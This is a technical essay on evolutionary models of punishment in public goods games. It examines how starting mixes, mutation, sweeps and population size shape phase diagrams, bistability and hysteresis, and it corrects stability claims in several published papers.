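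Setting x* equal to the starting share of punishers, x₀, gives the second kind of line for any start:

β = [c(1 − r/N) + γ(N − 1)] / [(N − 1)x₀] − γ.

| Starting share of punishers | Fine above which punishers take over, at r = 3 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.175 |
| Just under 100% | 0.1 |

Only the value in the last row coincides with the stability limit. The stable states do not change at the other four values. If the fine fell from 0.5 to 0.3, a population that already consists of punishers would not change, although the fine would cross the line in the half-and-half diagram.

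Feng and colleagues made this dependence visible by drawing the same game three times, with starts of 20%, 40% and 80% punishers. For r = 4 and a punishing cost of 0.1, the formula puts the line at fines of 0.65, 0.275 and about 0.09, while the stability limit stays at 0.05. Hintze and Adami wrote the starting share into their formula for the critical value of r. In the notation used here, and if all contributors punish, punishers take over above

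r = N[1 + (N − 1)γ − (N − 1)(β + γ)x₀].

With β = 0.4, this gives r = 3 if punishers make up half of the starting population and r = 6 if they make up only a quarter. Their "critical point" therefore depends on the starting mix.

*Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (2016) argues that because outcomes in a well-mixed population can depend on the initial state, no rigorous phase diagram can give the outcome from the parameter values alone. This is true of a diagram that does not specify the initial state. A diagram that does is rigorous, but it shows only the outcomes from that state, which is less than many readers will assume.

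The alternative is to draw the stability limits and give the region with several stable states its own colour. *The propensity for disobedience* (Crokidakis, 2026) does this for a model in which people either follow a rule or break it. Rule-breakers risk an official fine and face more disapproval when there are fewer of them. With the paper's main parameter values, general rule-breaking is the only stable state if the chance of being fined is below 6%, and general compliance is the only one if it is above 24%. Both are stable in between. A diagram drawn with half the people breaking the rule at the start would replace this band with a single line at 15%. The line would be at about 8% if one person in ten broke the rule at the start, and at about 22% if nine in ten did.

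*Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games* (2020) includes a diagram that shows both kinds of line. The transition lines come from runs that start with equal shares of each strategy. The edge of the bistable region comes from runs that start inside one phase. The parameter then moves in small steps, and each step starts from the mix where the previous one settled. The population stays in its old state until that state becomes unstable. In the five-player example, a population of punishers would persist as the fine fell from 0.5 to 0.1. A few defectors must remain in the mix throughout, because they could not return if they died out.

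Stability limits do not show how likely each outcome is. Li and colleagues point out that their maps show where the protected state is stable, not how large its basin is. To find the basins, they needed a separate calculation, which they ran at a single set of parameters from 45,451 starting mixes spread evenly over the triangle of three strategies. All but one led to one of three stable states. The exception was the population made up entirely of protectors, which is an unstable equilibrium and stays unchanged because there is no other strategy to copy. Halving the time step or running for longer changed no result.

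### A model with two punishment funds

*The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) contains single-start diagrams for a much more complex model. Groups of nine play a public goods game in which a contribution costs 1. Contributors can pay another 1 into a social punishment fund, and defectors can pay 1 into an antisocial one. Each fund multiplies its payments by m (ρ in the paper). It spends a share α of the result on punishing members of its own camp who did not pay into it, and the remaining 1 − α on punishing the opposite camp.

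The four types are punishing contributors (PC), plain contributors (C), punishing defectors (PD) and plain defectors (D). Plain contributors are the second-order free-riders of the earlier models. Punishing defectors are antisocial punishers. They fine contributors and plain defectors, whereas the paradoxical players of Hauert and colleagues fined only defectors.

Suppose a group has four punishing contributors, two plain contributors, one punishing defector and two plain defectors, with r = 6, m = 5 and α = 0.5. The six contributions return 4 to each member. The social fund totals 20, with half spent on punishing the two plain contributors and half on punishing the three defectors. The antisocial fund totals 5, with half spent on punishing the two plain defectors and half on punishing the six contributors.

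| Type | Share of the pool | Own payments | Fine from social fund | Fine from antisocial fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 4 | −2 | 0 | −0.42 | 1.58 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −5 | −0.42 | −2.42 |
| PD | 4 | −1 | −3.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| D | 4 | 0 | −3.33 | −1.25 | −4.58 + 4 = −0.58 |

The total fine depends only on what the punishers paid in. Offenders split it, so each loses less when there are more of them, and a lone offender bears the whole amount. Most earlier models instead fix the fine per offender, as Ishikawa and Fontanari did. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour 2021), the published version of the work, criticizes those models because the same payment buys more punishment when there are more people to punish.

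Players reproduce, or are imitated, in proportion to the exponential of their payoff. Each offspring has a probability of 0.001 of flipping its choice to contribute, and the same probability of flipping its choice to punish. Every run begins with a quarter of the population in each type. Salahshour solved the equations for an infinite population and simulated 10,000 players for 200 generations, and the results agreed closely.

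### The four phases

In each phase, one of the four types dominates. One diagram varies r and m with α fixed at 0.5. If m is small, punishment disappears, and plain defectors dominate up to r of about 9, the group size, with plain contributors dominating above it. If m is large, punishing defectors dominate at low r and punishing contributors at high r. The line between these two punishing phases lies below r = 9 and moves to lower r as m grows.

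The other diagram varies r and α with m fixed at 5. Punishment disappears when α is close to 0 or 1. In the wide range between, punishing defectors again dominate at low r and punishing contributors at high r, and contributors need a higher r to prevail as α increases.

Punishment fails at both α = 0 and α = 1 because each fund has two kinds of free-rider to deter. With α = 0, a plain contributor among punishing contributors saves the payment of 1 without penalty, so the punishing contributors dwindle. Punishing defectors dwindle in the same way. With α = 1, the social fund spends nothing on defectors, so a plain defector among punishing contributors saves 2 and gives up only r/9. Punishing defectors lose out too, because a plain contributor among them pays 1 to contribute instead of 1 to punish, escapes all fines and gets r/9 back.

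### When a uniform population resists a single deviant

The payoffs also determine, without simulation, which uniform populations are stable. As in the four-strategy game of Hauert and colleagues, the test is whether a single deviant would earn more than the residents. Here the deviant's eight co-players are all residents.

| Resident type | Residents earn | Lone PC earns | Lone C earns | Lone PD earns | Lone D earns |
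|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | r − 2 | – | r − 1 − 8αm | 8r/9 − 1 − 8(1 − α)m | 8r/9 − 8(1 − α)m |
| C | r − 1 | r − 2 | – | 8r/9 − 1 | 8r/9 |
| PD | −1 | r/9 − 2 − 8(1 − α)m | r/9 − 1 − 8(1 − α)m | – | −8αm |
| D | 0 | r/9 − 2 | r/9 − 1 | −1 | – |

Among punishing contributors, a plain contributor saves 1 and pays a fine of 8αm. A plain defector saves 2, loses the r/9 that her own contribution would have returned to her, and pays 8(1 − α)m. Comparing each deviant with the residents gives these conditions:

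- Punishing contributors are stable if 8αm > 1 and 8(1 − α)m > 2 − r/9.
- Punishing defectors are stable if 8αm > 1 and 8(1 − α)m > r/9.
- Plain contributors are stable if r > 9.
- Plain defectors are stable if r < 9.

The remaining deviants add no conditions, because each earns 1 less than another deviant or the residents. With α = 0.5, the conditions give the following stable populations.

| m | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 12 |
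|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | D | D | C |
| 0.3 | D, PD | D, PD | C, PC |
| 0.4 | D, PD | D, PD, PC | C, PC, PD |
| 1 or 5 | D, PD, PC | D, PD, PC | C, PC, PD |

The calculation leaves out mutation, which shifts the limits slightly because it keeps a few deviants in every population. The shift matters mostly near r = 9, where plain defectors and plain contributors swap stability. Salahshour tested separately whether the population jumps there.

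### The stability map beside the published diagram

Most of the published lines do not appear on this map. For r below 9, a population of punishing contributors is stable once m reaches a threshold that depends on r and is at most 0.47, and the stable states do not change as m rises from 1 to 5. Over that same range, the published diagram shows punishment going from extinction to dominance. The line there marks the value of m at which a population that starts with equal shares of the four strategies falls in a different basin.

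The average fines at the start show why that takes a much larger m. In a random group from the four equal quarters, a plain contributor has on average two punishing contributors among her eight co-players, and she usually shares their fines with other plain contributors. Averaged over all groups, she loses 0.9αm, whereas a lone deviant would lose 8αm. Paying 1 to avoid this loss is worthwhile only if αm exceeds 1.1. This requires m above 2.2 when α = 0.5, and α above 0.22 when m = 5, both about nine times the stability limits of 0.25 and 0.025. The published lines may not lie exactly at these values, since the mix starts to change in the first generation, but the gap is too wide to come from a detail of the calculation.

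The published diagram is therefore a poor guide to how persistent punishment would be. It labels the point r = 6, m = 1 with plain defectors, but if a society of punishing contributors already exists there, the model predicts that it will last, at least as long as shocks are small.

Salahshour recognises that the phases overlap, and writes that plain defectors, punishing defectors and punishing contributors are all stable throughout the diagram for r below 9. This agrees with the payoffs except at the edges. Below m = 0.25 in the first diagram, and below α = 0.025 in the second, plain defectors are the only stable population for r below 9. As α approaches 1, punishing contributors lose stability first, then punishing defectors.

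The 2021 paper adds diagrams that vary the payment into the punishment fund, and stability partly explains these too. If the payment is very small, punishing defectors dominate. With r = 5, m = 5 and α = 0.5, punishing contributors can resist a plain defector only if each pays more than 0.023, because smaller payments fund too little in fines to outweigh what the defector saves by not contributing. Punishing defectors resist every deviant at any positive payment. At very high payments neither punishing type prevails from the equal start, although both remain stable, so that part of the diagram again depends on the initial mix of the population.

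### How the learning rule moves a line

The line between punishing defectors and punishing contributors also depends on the learning rule. Salahshour takes the exponential of the payoff from a single game and then averages over the groups a player might be in, whereas the replicator equation averages the payoffs first. The order makes a large difference in a mixed population, but none for a lone deviant, because her eight co-players always play the same strategies.

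Average payoffs would put the line between punishing contributors and punishing defectors at r = 9. At the equal start, contributors and defectors suffer the same average fines from the opposite camp, about 0.5(1 − α)m. Contributing costs 1 and returns r/9, so the two camps have equal payoffs at r = 9. If only punishing contributors and punishing defectors remain, in equal numbers, then by this calculation the defectors win at every r below 9, whatever the values of m and α. In the published diagram, however, punishing contributors win at values of r well below 9.

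Comparing two possible groups shows where the difference comes from, with r = 5, m = 5 and α = 0.5. A player's co-players are six punishing contributors and two punishing defectors in the first group, and two punishing contributors and six punishing defectors in the second.

| Player | Payoff with six PC and two PD | Payoff with two PC and six PD | Average payoff | Average of the exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
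| Punishing contributor | 1.2 | −5.3 | −2.1 | 1.62 |
| Punishing defector | −2.7 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0.31 |

A contributor among contributors gets a good share of the pool and pays hardly any fines. A defector among contributors gets a similar share but pays heavy fines. Contributors' payoffs therefore vary more, and the exponential weights the highest ones heavily. The defector earns more on average, but the contributor has about five times as many imitators.

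With the same parameters and equal starting shares of the four types, the full calculation over all possible groups gives growth factors of 1.72 for punishing contributors, 1.26 for punishing defectors, 1.10 for plain contributors and 1.01 for plain defectors. After one generation, punishing contributors make up 34% of the population, even though their average payoff is lower than that of punishing defectors (−0.47 against −0.02). In a contest between equal numbers of the two punishing types, the switch comes at r of about 2.5 under Salahshour's rule, but would come at 9 if average payoffs decided the outcome.

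This weakens the paper's main claim, that costly punishment can establish cooperation in a well-mixed population without any other mechanism. The printed equations do produce that result, but at r below 9 it depends on players copying the winners of single games, including those who won by landing in a good group. If players instead judged a strategy by its average over many games, an equal start would favour punishing defectors for every r below 9. People may well copy conspicuous winners, but this assumption contributes more to the result than the punishment funds do.

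### Punishing defectors above r = 9

In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Salahshour writes that both kinds of defector become unstable when r exceeds 9, which would leave two stable phases. The instability follows from the payoffs for plain defectors but not for punishing defectors.

With r = 12, m = 5 and α = 0.5, everyone in a population of punishing defectors earns −1. A lone plain contributor gets back 1.33 from her contribution of 1, but the eight punishers around her spend 20 on fining her, which leaves her with −19.67. A punishing contributor would earn −20.67 and a plain defector −20. Even the best of these payoffs is almost 19 below the residents', a gap too large for a mutation rate of 0.001 to close. With these values of m and α, punishing defectors remain stable until r reaches 180, or 36 if m = 1.

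At r = 9, a contributor gets back exactly what they put in if nobody punishes. This threshold doesn't apply to punishing defectors, because they do punish, and their limit is r = 72(1 − α)m. The statement may describe what happens from the equal start, from which punishing defectors never win at such high r, but as a claim about stability it conflicts with the payoffs printed in the same paper. The conclusion that the population jumps between the two punishing phases still holds after the correction, since both are stable on either side of the line. The forecast changes for a population already in the antisocial state. Making the public good more productive would not release it, even at an r where each contribution returns more than the contributor put in.

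The 2021 paper repeats the claim for a variant of the model in which a fund that finds nobody to punish returns its money to those who paid in. Salahshour again lists only plain and punishing contributors as stable above r = 9. The refund makes punishing defectors even harder to displace, because in a population made up only of them, they get back m times what they paid in. With r = 12, m = 5 and α = 0.5, each earns 4, and the most successful deviant earns about −18.

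The refund also affects plain defectors, whom the paper counts as stable for all r below 9. A lone punishing defector among plain defectors finds no contributors to fine, so the fund returns that part of her payment. She pays 1 and gets back (1 − α)m. At α = 0.5 she gains once m exceeds 2, and punishing defectors then spread from a single player. A lone punishing contributor among plain contributors also gets back more than she pays once m exceeds 2. This is why punishment can take over in the variant even with α = 0. It also means some lines in the variant's diagram can be true stability limits, which hold for any start.

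## Testing whether a transition is discontinuous

A line on a phase diagram marks where the dominant strategy changes, but the change may be a jump or a steep slope. Crokidakis gives an example of a slope in a second version of the rule-breaking model, where breaking the rule becomes less attractive as more people do it. With the paper's parameter values, the share of rule-breakers falls continuously from 100% to zero as the chance of a fine rises from 8% to 12%. Someone who ran the model only at 5% and 15% would see everyone breaking the rule at the first value and no one breaking it at the second, and could easily mistake the slope for a jump.

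A transition can be discontinuous without bistability. In the public goods game without punishment, the population jumps from defection to contribution at r = N. Llabrés and colleagues point out that this is the only value at which every mix of defectors and contributors stays unchanged. No range of r has two stable states, so the outcome on either side of r = N doesn't depend on the population's history. A test for two stable states will miss this jump.

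Modellers use three main tests, each of which can give a false answer. They start the population from opposite extremes, sweep a parameter slowly up and down, or plot the distribution of outcomes as they enlarge the population.

### Starting from opposite extremes

The simplest test is to run the model twice with the same parameter values, starting once from each extreme mix of strategies. If the two runs settle in different mixes, the population is bistable at those values.

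Salahshour applied this test to the line near r = 9, where plain defectors and plain contributors swap stability. One run started with only plain contributors and the other with only plain defectors. With the punishment multiplier m at 1.8, the runs ended in different mixes over a small range of r close to 9. With m at 1.6, they ended in the same mix at every r, and the share of contributors rose smoothly with r. The two outcomes merge at a critical point between these values of m. Below it, the population changes gradually from defection to contribution with no transition, much as water above a certain pressure turns from liquid to vapour without boiling.

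The test can find two outcomes where there is only one stable state. Under the plain replicator equation, a population made up only of defectors never changes, even at r = 12, where contributing would spread from a single contributor. A modeller therefore has to add a few players of the other type or include mutation, as Salahshour did at a rate of 0.001.

Stopping too early can also leave a gap between two runs that would eventually converge. At r = 9 without punishment, payoffs favour neither strategy, so only mutation moves the population, and it closes the gap by 0.2% per generation. If one run starts with all contributors and the other with none, their shares of contributors would still differ by 67 percentage points after 200 generations, the length of the simulations behind Salahshour's phase diagrams. After 2,000 generations the gap would be about 2 points.

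The test can also miss stable states, because it finds only those reached from the chosen starting conditions. At m = 1.6 and r = 9, the payoffs also give two other stable states, a uniform population of punishing contributors and a uniform population of punishing defectors. Salahshour's result at m = 1.6 therefore means only that plain contributors and plain defectors no longer form separate phases. The population still has more than one possible outcome.

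### Sweeping a parameter up and down

In a sweep, the modeller starts in one phase and changes a parameter in small steps, letting the population settle after each step, and then reverses direction. If the two directions give different outcomes over some range of the parameter, the population shows hysteresis.

For example, in the game between punishers and defectors, again with groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.2, a population of punishers with a trickle of defectors persists as the fine falls to the stability limit of 0.1. Below that limit, cooperation collapses. When the fine rises again, cooperation does not return at 0.1, 0.5 or even 10. The hysteresis loop never closes because no punishers are left to impose the fine.

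With the same payoffs, the outcome changes at a fine of 0.1 in a downward sweep, at 0.4 in new runs that start half and half, and never in an upward sweep. Salahshour correctly infers from the overlap of stable phases that the transitions between them are discontinuous. Two separate stable states cannot turn into each other gradually, but their overlap does not determine where the jump occurs.

Some hysteresis loops close, as in the first version of Crokidakis's model, where sweeping the chance of a fine traces a loop between the two stability limits, 6% and 24%. The loop closes because the authorities fine rule-breakers even when nobody else objects. Its width, 18 percentage points, equals the strength of social pressure (0.9) divided by the size of the fine (5).

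#### A sweep in a simulated population

Hintze and Adami swept r in a simulated population of 1,024 players, who played in random groups of five. Each player inherited two probabilities, one of contributing and one of punishing. Mutation replaced either of them with a random number in 2% of offspring. They set the fine at 0.8 and the punishing cost at 0.2, but these are totals over the four co-players, so each punisher takes 0.2 from a defector and pays 0.05.

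If a share P of the population punishes, a defector loses 0.8P on average. Withholding saves her 1 − r/5. The two are equal at

r = 5(1 − 0.8P) = 5 − 4P.

Hintze and Adami call this the critical line. It puts the change at r = 5 if nobody punishes and r = 3 if half the population does. Their simulations, which fixed the probability of punishing at five levels from 0 to 1, matched it.

When the probability of punishing can evolve, P depends on what the population is already doing. Punishers are rare among defectors, so contributors need an r not far below 5 to spread. They are more common among contributors, so cooperation can survive at a lower r. This produced a loop. Cooperation collapsed near 4.15 as r fell, which on the critical line corresponds to about 21% punishers, but the population kept defecting well beyond that value as r rose again. One sentence in the paper's theory section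 reverses these directions, but the simulations and the payoffs both support the directions given here. In *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014), a review that presents a version of the same sweep, contributions crossed 50% at about 4.7 as r rose and 4.2 as r fell.

Hintze and Adami also ran a control without punishment, which showed a much weaker loop. The review calls the effect without punishment "essentially absent". Bistability cannot explain a loop in the control, because without fines the advantage of contributing does not depend on how many others contribute. The likely cause is that the population responds slowly to changes in r. Near r = 5, payoffs hardly favour either behaviour, so only mutation erases the effect of earlier values of r. Each update replaced 2% of the players, and 2% of the newcomers had a new random probability of contributing, so this takes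 about 2,500 updates. If r changes noticeably within that time, the population lags behind whether r is rising or falling, which produces a loop.

#### Slowing the sweep down

Repeating the sweep at lower speeds distinguishes lag from bistability, a check physicists also use on magnets and other materials. According to *Hysteresis in magnets* (2025), as the sweep slows down, the area of the loop approaches a constant above zero in a bistable system but shrinks in proportion to the sweep's speed in a system with only one state to follow.

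How quickly the area shrinks as the sweep slows also matters, because a loop caused by bistability is larger than its final area at any finite speed. *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis* (2026) finds that this excess grows as the speed to the power 1/3 in slow sweeps and 2/3 in fast ones. Suppose a loop has an area of 0.5 and the modeller slows the sweep eightfold. If the whole loop is lag and its area is proportional to the speed, the area falls to about 0.06. If bistability accounts for 0.3 of the area, the excess of 0.2 falls to between 0.05 and 0.1, so the total is still 0.35 to 0.4. The exponents come from physical materials, so a modeller should measure the trend at several speeds rather than assume they apply to the model.

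Lag also shifts the parameter value at which a real collapse appears. In the game between punishers and defectors, suppose defectors make up 0.1% of the population when the falling fine reaches 0.1. They now have an advantage, but it is tiny at first and they need time to multiply. If the fine falls by 0.001 per unit of time, cooperation collapses only at a fine of about 0.05. If it falls ten times more slowly, cooperation collapses at about 0.09.

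Very slow sweeps are not always feasible. *Dynamic Hysteresis Across a Dissipative Multi-Mode Phase Transition* (2023) reports an experiment with atoms in which the hysteresis loop should vanish for an infinitely slow sweep. The loop's measured area scaled as the sweep time to the power −0.87, close to the expected −1, but the steady loss of atoms ruled out longer sweeps.

In simulations of finite populations, the hysteresis loop disappears if the parameter is swept extremely slowly, because even a bistable population has time to switch by chance in both directions between its stable states. If the loop comes from bistability, it persists at lower sweep speeds in larger populations.

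### How mutation rounds a jump

Mutation can remove bistability altogether. If each player switches to the other strategy at a rate μ, punishers gain μ(1 − x) from the defectors and lose μx to them. The equation for the share x of punishers becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(Ax − B) + μ(1 − 2x).

The new term pulls the population towards equal shares, whatever the payoffs. The algebra is simplest when the threshold without mutation is at one half, which means B = A/2. Both terms then contain the factor x − 1/2, and the equation becomes

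dx/dt = (x − 1/2)[Ax(1 − x) − 2μ].

One equilibrium is at x = 1/2. Any others must satisfy x(1 − x) = 2μ/A. Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, other equilibria exist only if μ is below A/8. There are then two, both stable, and x = 1/2 is the threshold between them. They merge with x = 1/2 at μ = A/8, and above that rate the population always ends up half and half.

In the five-player example with a fine of 0.4, the threshold is at one half and A is 2.4, so bistability ends at μ = 0.3. The two stable mixes have 0.8% and 99.2% punishers at μ = 0.01, 9% and 91% at μ = 0.1, and 21% and 79% at μ = 0.2.

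These rates are on the same scale as the payoffs, so they are not probabilities. The imitation rule behind the replicator equation divides payoff gaps by the largest possible gap, which is 2 here, so a rate of 0.3 means roughly one update in seven is a random switch. Removing bistability takes a lot of randomness when fines are this strong.

Smaller amounts of mutation change the sweep of the fine. Solving the equation for other fines gives the two ends of the loop:

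| Mutation rate μ | Cooperation collapses below | Cooperation returns above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | No loop | No loop |

Mutation closes the hysteresis loop because it keeps a few punishers among the defectors, and a large enough fine lets those few spread. It also makes cooperation collapse earlier as the fine is lowered, because it keeps a few defectors among the punishers, who have to pay for fining them. Above μ = 0.3, the share of punishers changes smoothly with the fine, but it can change fast enough to look like a jump on a coarse grid. At μ = 0.35, for example, it rises from 40% to 60% as the fine goes from 0.37 to 0.42.

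Without punishment, any mutation smooths the jump. Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, combine random switching with copying errors and find a single equilibrium when r is below the group size, with fewer than half the population contributing. With random switching alone, groups of five, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, the equation above gives 29% contributors at r = 4.9 and 71% at r = 5.1, whereas without mutation the share would jump from 0 to 100%. Hintze and Adami saw the same smoothing in their runs without punishment. Cooperation appeared well before r = 5 and passed 50% close to it, and the steepness of the rise changed when they halved the mutation rate.

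Mutation probably also explains why their loop with punishment was narrow. On their critical line, a population of defectors with no punishers would persist up to r = 5. When there are no defectors to punish, the probability of punishing among contributors drifts and averages one half, so cooperation would survive down to r = 3. The simulated loop ran only from about r = 4.2 to 4.7. Mutation brings some contributors and punishers into a defecting population, which lets it switch to cooperation at a lower r. It also keeps some defectors among the contributors, so punishing always lowers a player's payoff and fewer players do it.

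Other kinds of randomness can have the same effect. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) studies players who don't imitate others and tend to switch strategy when their payoff falls short of their aspiration. When there was little randomness in switching, the final level of cooperation often depended on the starting level. With more randomness, this dependence disappeared, and the final level varied smoothly with the payoffs in most regions. But in one of the games, increasing the randomness caused a jump, because the outer stable states vanished suddenly instead of merging with the middle one.

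#### Why Salahshour's two outcomes merge

The condition μ < A/8 also explains the critical point between m = 1.6 and m = 1.8. In a population of plain contributors and plain defectors, mutation keeps about 0.16% of each camp punishing. With α = 0.5, both camps pay the same total in fines, so each member of the smaller camp loses more. The more common behaviour therefore has a slight advantage, which grows as it becomes more common. A measures the same kind of feedback in the equation above.

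With equal shares of contributors and defectors, the printed payoff formulas give an estimate for A of about 0.0078 at m = 1.6 and 0.0083 at m = 1.8. Bistability requires A to be above 8μ, which is 0.008 at Salahshour's mutation rate. The estimated critical point is therefore at m of about 1.7, inside the interval that Salahshour found by starting from opposite extremes. A lower mutation rate would hardly move this point, because the smoothing of the jump and the number of stray punishers that cause it are both proportional to μ.

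### Plotting every outcome and enlarging the population

Averaging over runs can hide a jump. Suppose 70 of 100 runs end with 98% contributors and the other 30 end with 2%. The average is 69%, but no run ended near that level. If r increases a little, a few more runs end in cooperation and the average rises a little. The curve of averages is therefore smooth, although each run ends close to one extreme or the other.

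Many of Hintze and Adami's results are averages of this kind. They take the critical value of r to be the point where the average over 100 runs passes 50%, and their hysteresis curves are also averages over 100 runs. At r = 4, the average probability of contributing was about 0.7. Players could have steadily contributed about 70% of the time, or the runs could have spent about 70% of their time in a cooperative state and the rest in a defecting one. Hintze and Adami expect a population near the critical point to alternate between periods of cooperation and defection, which a time average also hides.

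Averages have misled physicists too. *Phase Transition in Heisenberg Stacked Triangular Antiferromagnets* (2008) examines a model magnet whose average energy shows no jump at the transition, although a histogram of the energies has two separate peaks. The paper explains that averaging "erases away the bimodal distribution".

A histogram of outcomes avoids this problem. Salahshour ran the model for 150,000 generations near r = 9, discarded the first 1,000, and recorded how often each share of plain contributors occurred. At m = 2, a population of 10,000 switched between mostly contributors and mostly defectors, and the histogram had two peaks. The histogram also had two peaks at m = 1.25, although the equations for an infinite population give a smooth crossover there. When Salahshour increased the population to 80,000, the peaks at m = 1.25 became one, while those at m = 2 remained.

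Chance produces the false peaks. In a finite population, the share of contributors wanders at random, and it wanders most when the two types are equally common. The population tends to drift away from the middle and to linger near one of the extremes, where there is little variety left to copy, until mutation brings it back. If random copying changes x with a variance of x(1 − x)/M per generation, the share of time the population spends at x is proportional to

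[x(1 − x)]^(2Mμ − 1) · exp(MA(x − 1/2)²).

This curve has a dip at x = 1/2, and therefore two peaks, if

μ < A/8 + 1/(2M).

The first term on the right is the large-population limit when the system is truly bistable, and the second is the contribution of chance, which disappears as the population grows.

In Salahshour's model, M has to be much smaller than the number of players. At r = 9, each additional contributor in a group multiplies the expected number of offspring of everyone in it by about 2.7, so a few lucky groups produce much of the next generation. A rough calculation suggests that chance effects are as strong as in a population about a tenth of the size where everyone has the same expected number of offspring. By this measure, a population of 10,000 is equivalent to one of about 900, and a population of 80,000 to one of about 7,000.

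At m = 1.25, the estimate of A is 0.0065, so the right-hand side is 0.0014 for the smaller population and 0.0009 for the larger one. The mutation rate of 0.001 lies between these values, which is why the histogram has two peaks for the smaller population and one for the larger. At m = 2, A is about 0.0089, and A/8 alone exceeds the mutation rate, so two peaks should remain at any population size.

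This effect matters much less in Hintze and Adami's simulations, although their population had only 1,024 players. Their mutation rate of 2% is about forty times 1/(2M), so chance alone would not split the population into two groups. The greater concern in their results is that mutation may round the transition.

No single lattice size is large enough to test every transition. *Phase transitions in the frustrated Ising model on the square lattice* (2012) describes a magnet model whose transitions are all continuous, yet at one setting two peaks appeared when the lattice reached about 1,000 sites on a side and disappeared at about 2,000. In the antiferromagnet, the jump is real, but the two peaks appeared only once the lattice had 120 sites on a side, so smaller simulations would have suggested a continuous transition. The trend with increasing size is more informative than any single histogram.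 If the jump is real, the dip between the peaks deepens as the system grows and the peaks stay apart. In the magnet with the false peaks, the peaks slowly moved together and the dip hardly deepened.

Larger populations switch between stable states less often, so a run may never leave its first state. Its histogram then has one peak even if the transition is discontinuous. The modeller therefore also has to start runs from both extremes, and these runs have to be longer on a lattice, where the approach to equilibrium can be very slow.

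## Checking the diagram when people interact only with neighbours

In a well-mixed population, even a fixed starting mix of strategies may not determine the outcome. *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* reports simulations of ten million players, with the strategies starting in equal shares. At some parameter values, runs that differed only in their random numbers ended with different winners. On a large enough lattice, each pair of parameter values gave a single outcome.

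A lattice here is a square grid whose edges wrap around, with one player on each site. In most of the models below, each player forms a group with her four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the groups centred on them, so she plays five five-player games. She then compares her total payoff with one neighbour's, and the more the neighbour earned, the more likely she is to copy the neighbour's strategy. In one step, each player gets on average one chance to copy.

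Because players copy only their neighbours, strategies form patches, and most changes happen at the borders between them. Perc and colleagues explain that the starting state can therefore matter less on a very large lattice, because a random start gives many different patches a chance to form and the strongest can then spread over the whole lattice.

### Which side of a border advances

For punishers and defectors, a short calculation shows which patch grows. Let x be the share of punishers at position z along a line. Payoffs change x as in the replicator equation, and copying between neighbouring places evens out differences in x. If s is the strength of this evening-out, then

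∂x/∂t = s ∂²x/∂z² + x(1 − x)(Ax − B).

Suppose everyone far to the left punishes, everyone far to the right defects, and the border moves to the right at speed v without changing shape. Bliman and Vauchelet (2017), in *Establishing Traveling Wave in Bistable Reaction-Diffusion System by Feedback*, use this kind of equation to study how a bacterium spreads among mosquitoes. To find the direction of the border, they multiply the equation by the border's slope and integrate over the whole line. The evening-out term integrates to zero because x is flat at both ends, which leaves

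v × (a positive number) = ∫₀¹ x(1 − x)(Ax − B) dx = A/12 − B/6.

Punishers advance if the integral is positive, which means that x* = B/A is below one half. In the example with groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.2, the integral is 0.033 at a fine of 0.5 and −0.033 at a fine of 0.3. The direction of advance reverses at a fine of 0.4.

A well-mixed population that starts with half punishers and half defectors switches at the same fine. The earlier diagram for that start therefore also applies to a spatial population with a large enough patch of each type. At a fine of 0.3, a population of punishers can still resist a few scattered defectors, but a large patch of defectors will spread through it.

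The patch has to be large because a small one has too many outsiders around it. In Bliman and Vauchelet's simulations of infected mosquitoes released along a line, releases over a strip of width 2 started a wave that kept spreading, but the same releases over a strip of width 1 failed. In the punishment game, a straight border moves at speed v = √(sA/2) × (1 − 2x*), and a round patch needs a radius of more than roughly s/v to grow. At a fine of 0.41, the border moves about nine times more slowly than at 0.5, so the smallest patch that can grow is about nine times as wide. Simulations near a transition therefore need larger lattices and longer runs.

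Hofbauer (1999), in *The spatially dominant equilibrium of a game*, calls a state "spatially dominant" if it takes over the whole space once it prevails on a large enough part of it. The one-half rule is a special case that requires the payoff difference to be linear in x. In the earlier game where contributions are multiplied by a larger factor R only if all five members contribute, the payoff difference is (R − 1.1)x⁴ − 0.78. The integral is positive for R above 6.56, where the threshold is 61%, so contributors can advance even with a threshold above one half. The one-half rule also assumes that both types spread equally easily, and *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's* notes that differences in these rates can play an important role.

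### Counting payoffs on the grid

The equation treats space as smooth and gives players at each point the average payoff for the local mix of strategies. On a real grid, a player's payoff depends on exactly where her neighbours are. The table adds up the payoffs a punisher and a defector next to her each get from their five games, with the same parameter values as before.

| Position | Punisher's total minus defector's total | Punisher earns more if the fine exceeds |
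|---|---|---|
| Lone punisher among defectors | 2β − 7.2 | 3.6 |
| First punisher across a straight border | 9β − 5.8 | 0.64 |
| Punisher at the corner of a square patch | 5β − 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Punisher on a straight border | 7β + 0.2 | 0 |
| Punisher next to a lone defector | 20β − 3.6 | 0.18 |

The smooth rule's value of 0.4 lies in the middle of this range. At that fine, a punisher on a straight border earns 3 more than the defector opposite her, who will probably copy her. But the new punisher then sticks out into the defectors' territory and earns 2.2 less than the defector beside her, so she may well switch back. This calculation cannot give the exact transition point, which is why researchers run simulations, but it explains why small patches shrink, since they consist mostly of corners.

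The first row also differs from the well-mixed model, in which a single punisher cannot spread however large the fine. On a grid, she can spread if the fine exceeds 3.6, because she fines the players who compare themselves with her.

Without punishment, defectors advance under the smooth rule at every r below 5. On the grid, a contributor on a straight border earns more than the defector opposite her once r exceeds 2.27, but a lone defector among contributors earns more than they do until r exceeds 8.33. Patches of contributors can therefore grow along their borders while defectors keep breaking into them. In the simulations that Perc and colleagues review, the two types coexist once r reaches about 3.74.

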